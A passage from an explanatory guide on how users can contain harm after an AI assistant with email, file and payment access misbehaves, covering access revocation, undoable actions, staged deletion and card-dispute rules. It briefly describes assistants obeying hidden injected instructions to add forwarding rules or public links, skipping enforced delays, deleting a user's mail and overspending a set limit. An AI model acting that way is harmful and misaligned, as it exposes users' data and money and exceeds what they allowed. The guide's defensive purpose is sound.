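It is therefore safer to withdraw access at the service itself. An email provider usually lists the outside apps connected to an account, and removing the assistant there works even if its own settings are unclear. If the assistant logged in through a browser, the user also has to end that session. If it ever saw the password, the user has to change the password too.

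Some access can remain after the user stops the assistant and cancels its token. An assistant that followed a hidden instruction might have created a public link to a folder, or a rule that forwards every new email to a stranger. The email provider would keep forwarding messages because the rule belongs to the user's account. The user has to delete the rule separately, and the log should show when the assistant created it.

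### Data the assistant has already read

Revoking access to the inbox stops the assistant from reading more email, but copies of earlier messages may remain in the conversation, the assistant's saved notes, the log and the provider's servers. Michael and Roesner found that only one of the 21 proposals, GAAP, addressed the risk of private data reaching the company that provides the agent. The user can delete the notes and ask the company to delete the rest, but usually cannot check that it has done so. If the assistant has already sent the data to someone else, the user has no control over that copy.

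Users can make some stolen data useless, for example by changing a password or having the bank replace a card number. A home address or a diagnosis can't be replaced like this. Someone choosing which accounts to connect could therefore reasonably treat a folder of medical letters as more sensitive than a stored password, even though the password looks more dangerous.

### Which actions the user can undo

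Actions that seem similar can differ greatly in how easily the user can reverse them.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | What remains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Save a draft | Yes | Nothing outside the account |
| Send an email with a delay | Yes, until the delay ends | Nothing, if the user cancels in time |
| Send an email immediately | No, though the user can send a correction | The recipient's copy |
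| Move an email to the trash | Yes, until the service empties the trash | Nothing |
| Delete a file permanently | Only from a backup | The loss of any changes since the backup |
| Buy something refundable | Mostly, until the refund deadline | Possible fees, and the work of returning it |
| Pay a nonrefundable deposit | Only if the restaurant agrees | Usually the full cost |
| Give a stranger the user's address | No | The stranger knows the address |

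A delay gives the user time to cancel an action that would otherwise be irreversible. Gmail can hold an outgoing message for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough for a person who spots a typo just after pressing "send" but far too short for an assistant that writes to people while its user is asleep. An assistant could instead hold messages in an outbox for ten minutes and notify the user, with a longer wait for messages to anyone the user has never written to.

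Staged deletion does the same for files and email. The assistant may move items to the trash, but only the user or a timer can delete them permanently. Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days, and Google offers outside software a permission that allows most changes to a mailbox but not deletion that bypasses the trash. An assistant limited to that permission could still have moved Yue's messages to the trash, but she would have had a month to restore them.

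The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice a mistake and act. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip. If a mistaken deletion went unnoticed for that long, a trash folder that keeps files for 30 days would no longer have them. Code outside the model also has to enforce the delay, because the assistant might otherwise skip it to finish a task sooner.

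Delaying an action can defeat its purpose. A message saying "I'm running ten minutes late" is useless if it arrives after ten minutes, and a restaurant may give the table to someone else before the deposit is sent. Staged deletion also keeps files that the user may have wanted gone for privacy reasons. Delays suit cleaning up an inbox much better than arranging a dinner for the same evening, when it is more practical to ask the user to confirm each message or payment before it is sent.

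When an action can't be reversed, someone may still be able to reduce its consequences. If the police had forwarded the false tip, Anthropic couldn't have unsent it, but an early warning might have saved detectives from looking for a witness who didn't exist.

### Getting the money back

A card payment by an assistant can be easier to reverse than a message, because the card's ordinary protections may apply. In the United States, a credit card holder can dispute a charge for goods or services that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, normally within 60 days of the statement. If a restaurant took a deposit and then had no table, the user would have a good case. Recovering a bank transfer to the wrong account is usually harder. A single-use card number doesn't help recover the first payment.

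Legal protections against unauthorized payments may not cover an assistant that exceeds its instructions. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to 50 dollars, but a charge counts as unauthorized only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. If a user gives an assistant a card and a 40-dollar limit for booking dinner, and it pays a 60-dollar deposit, the user may struggle to show that the charge was unauthorized. The protections for debit cards and other electronic transfers generally exclude payments by someone the customer gave the means of access, until the customer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorized. These rules refer to people, so how they apply to software is debatable.

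The user should therefore tell the bank as soon as they withdraw the assistant's access, and keep the log. A log showing a request for "up to 40 dollars" and a payment of 60 dollars is the best evidence that the assistant exceeded its instructions. It won't settle the legal question, but it may persuade the restaurant to refund the difference without a dispute.
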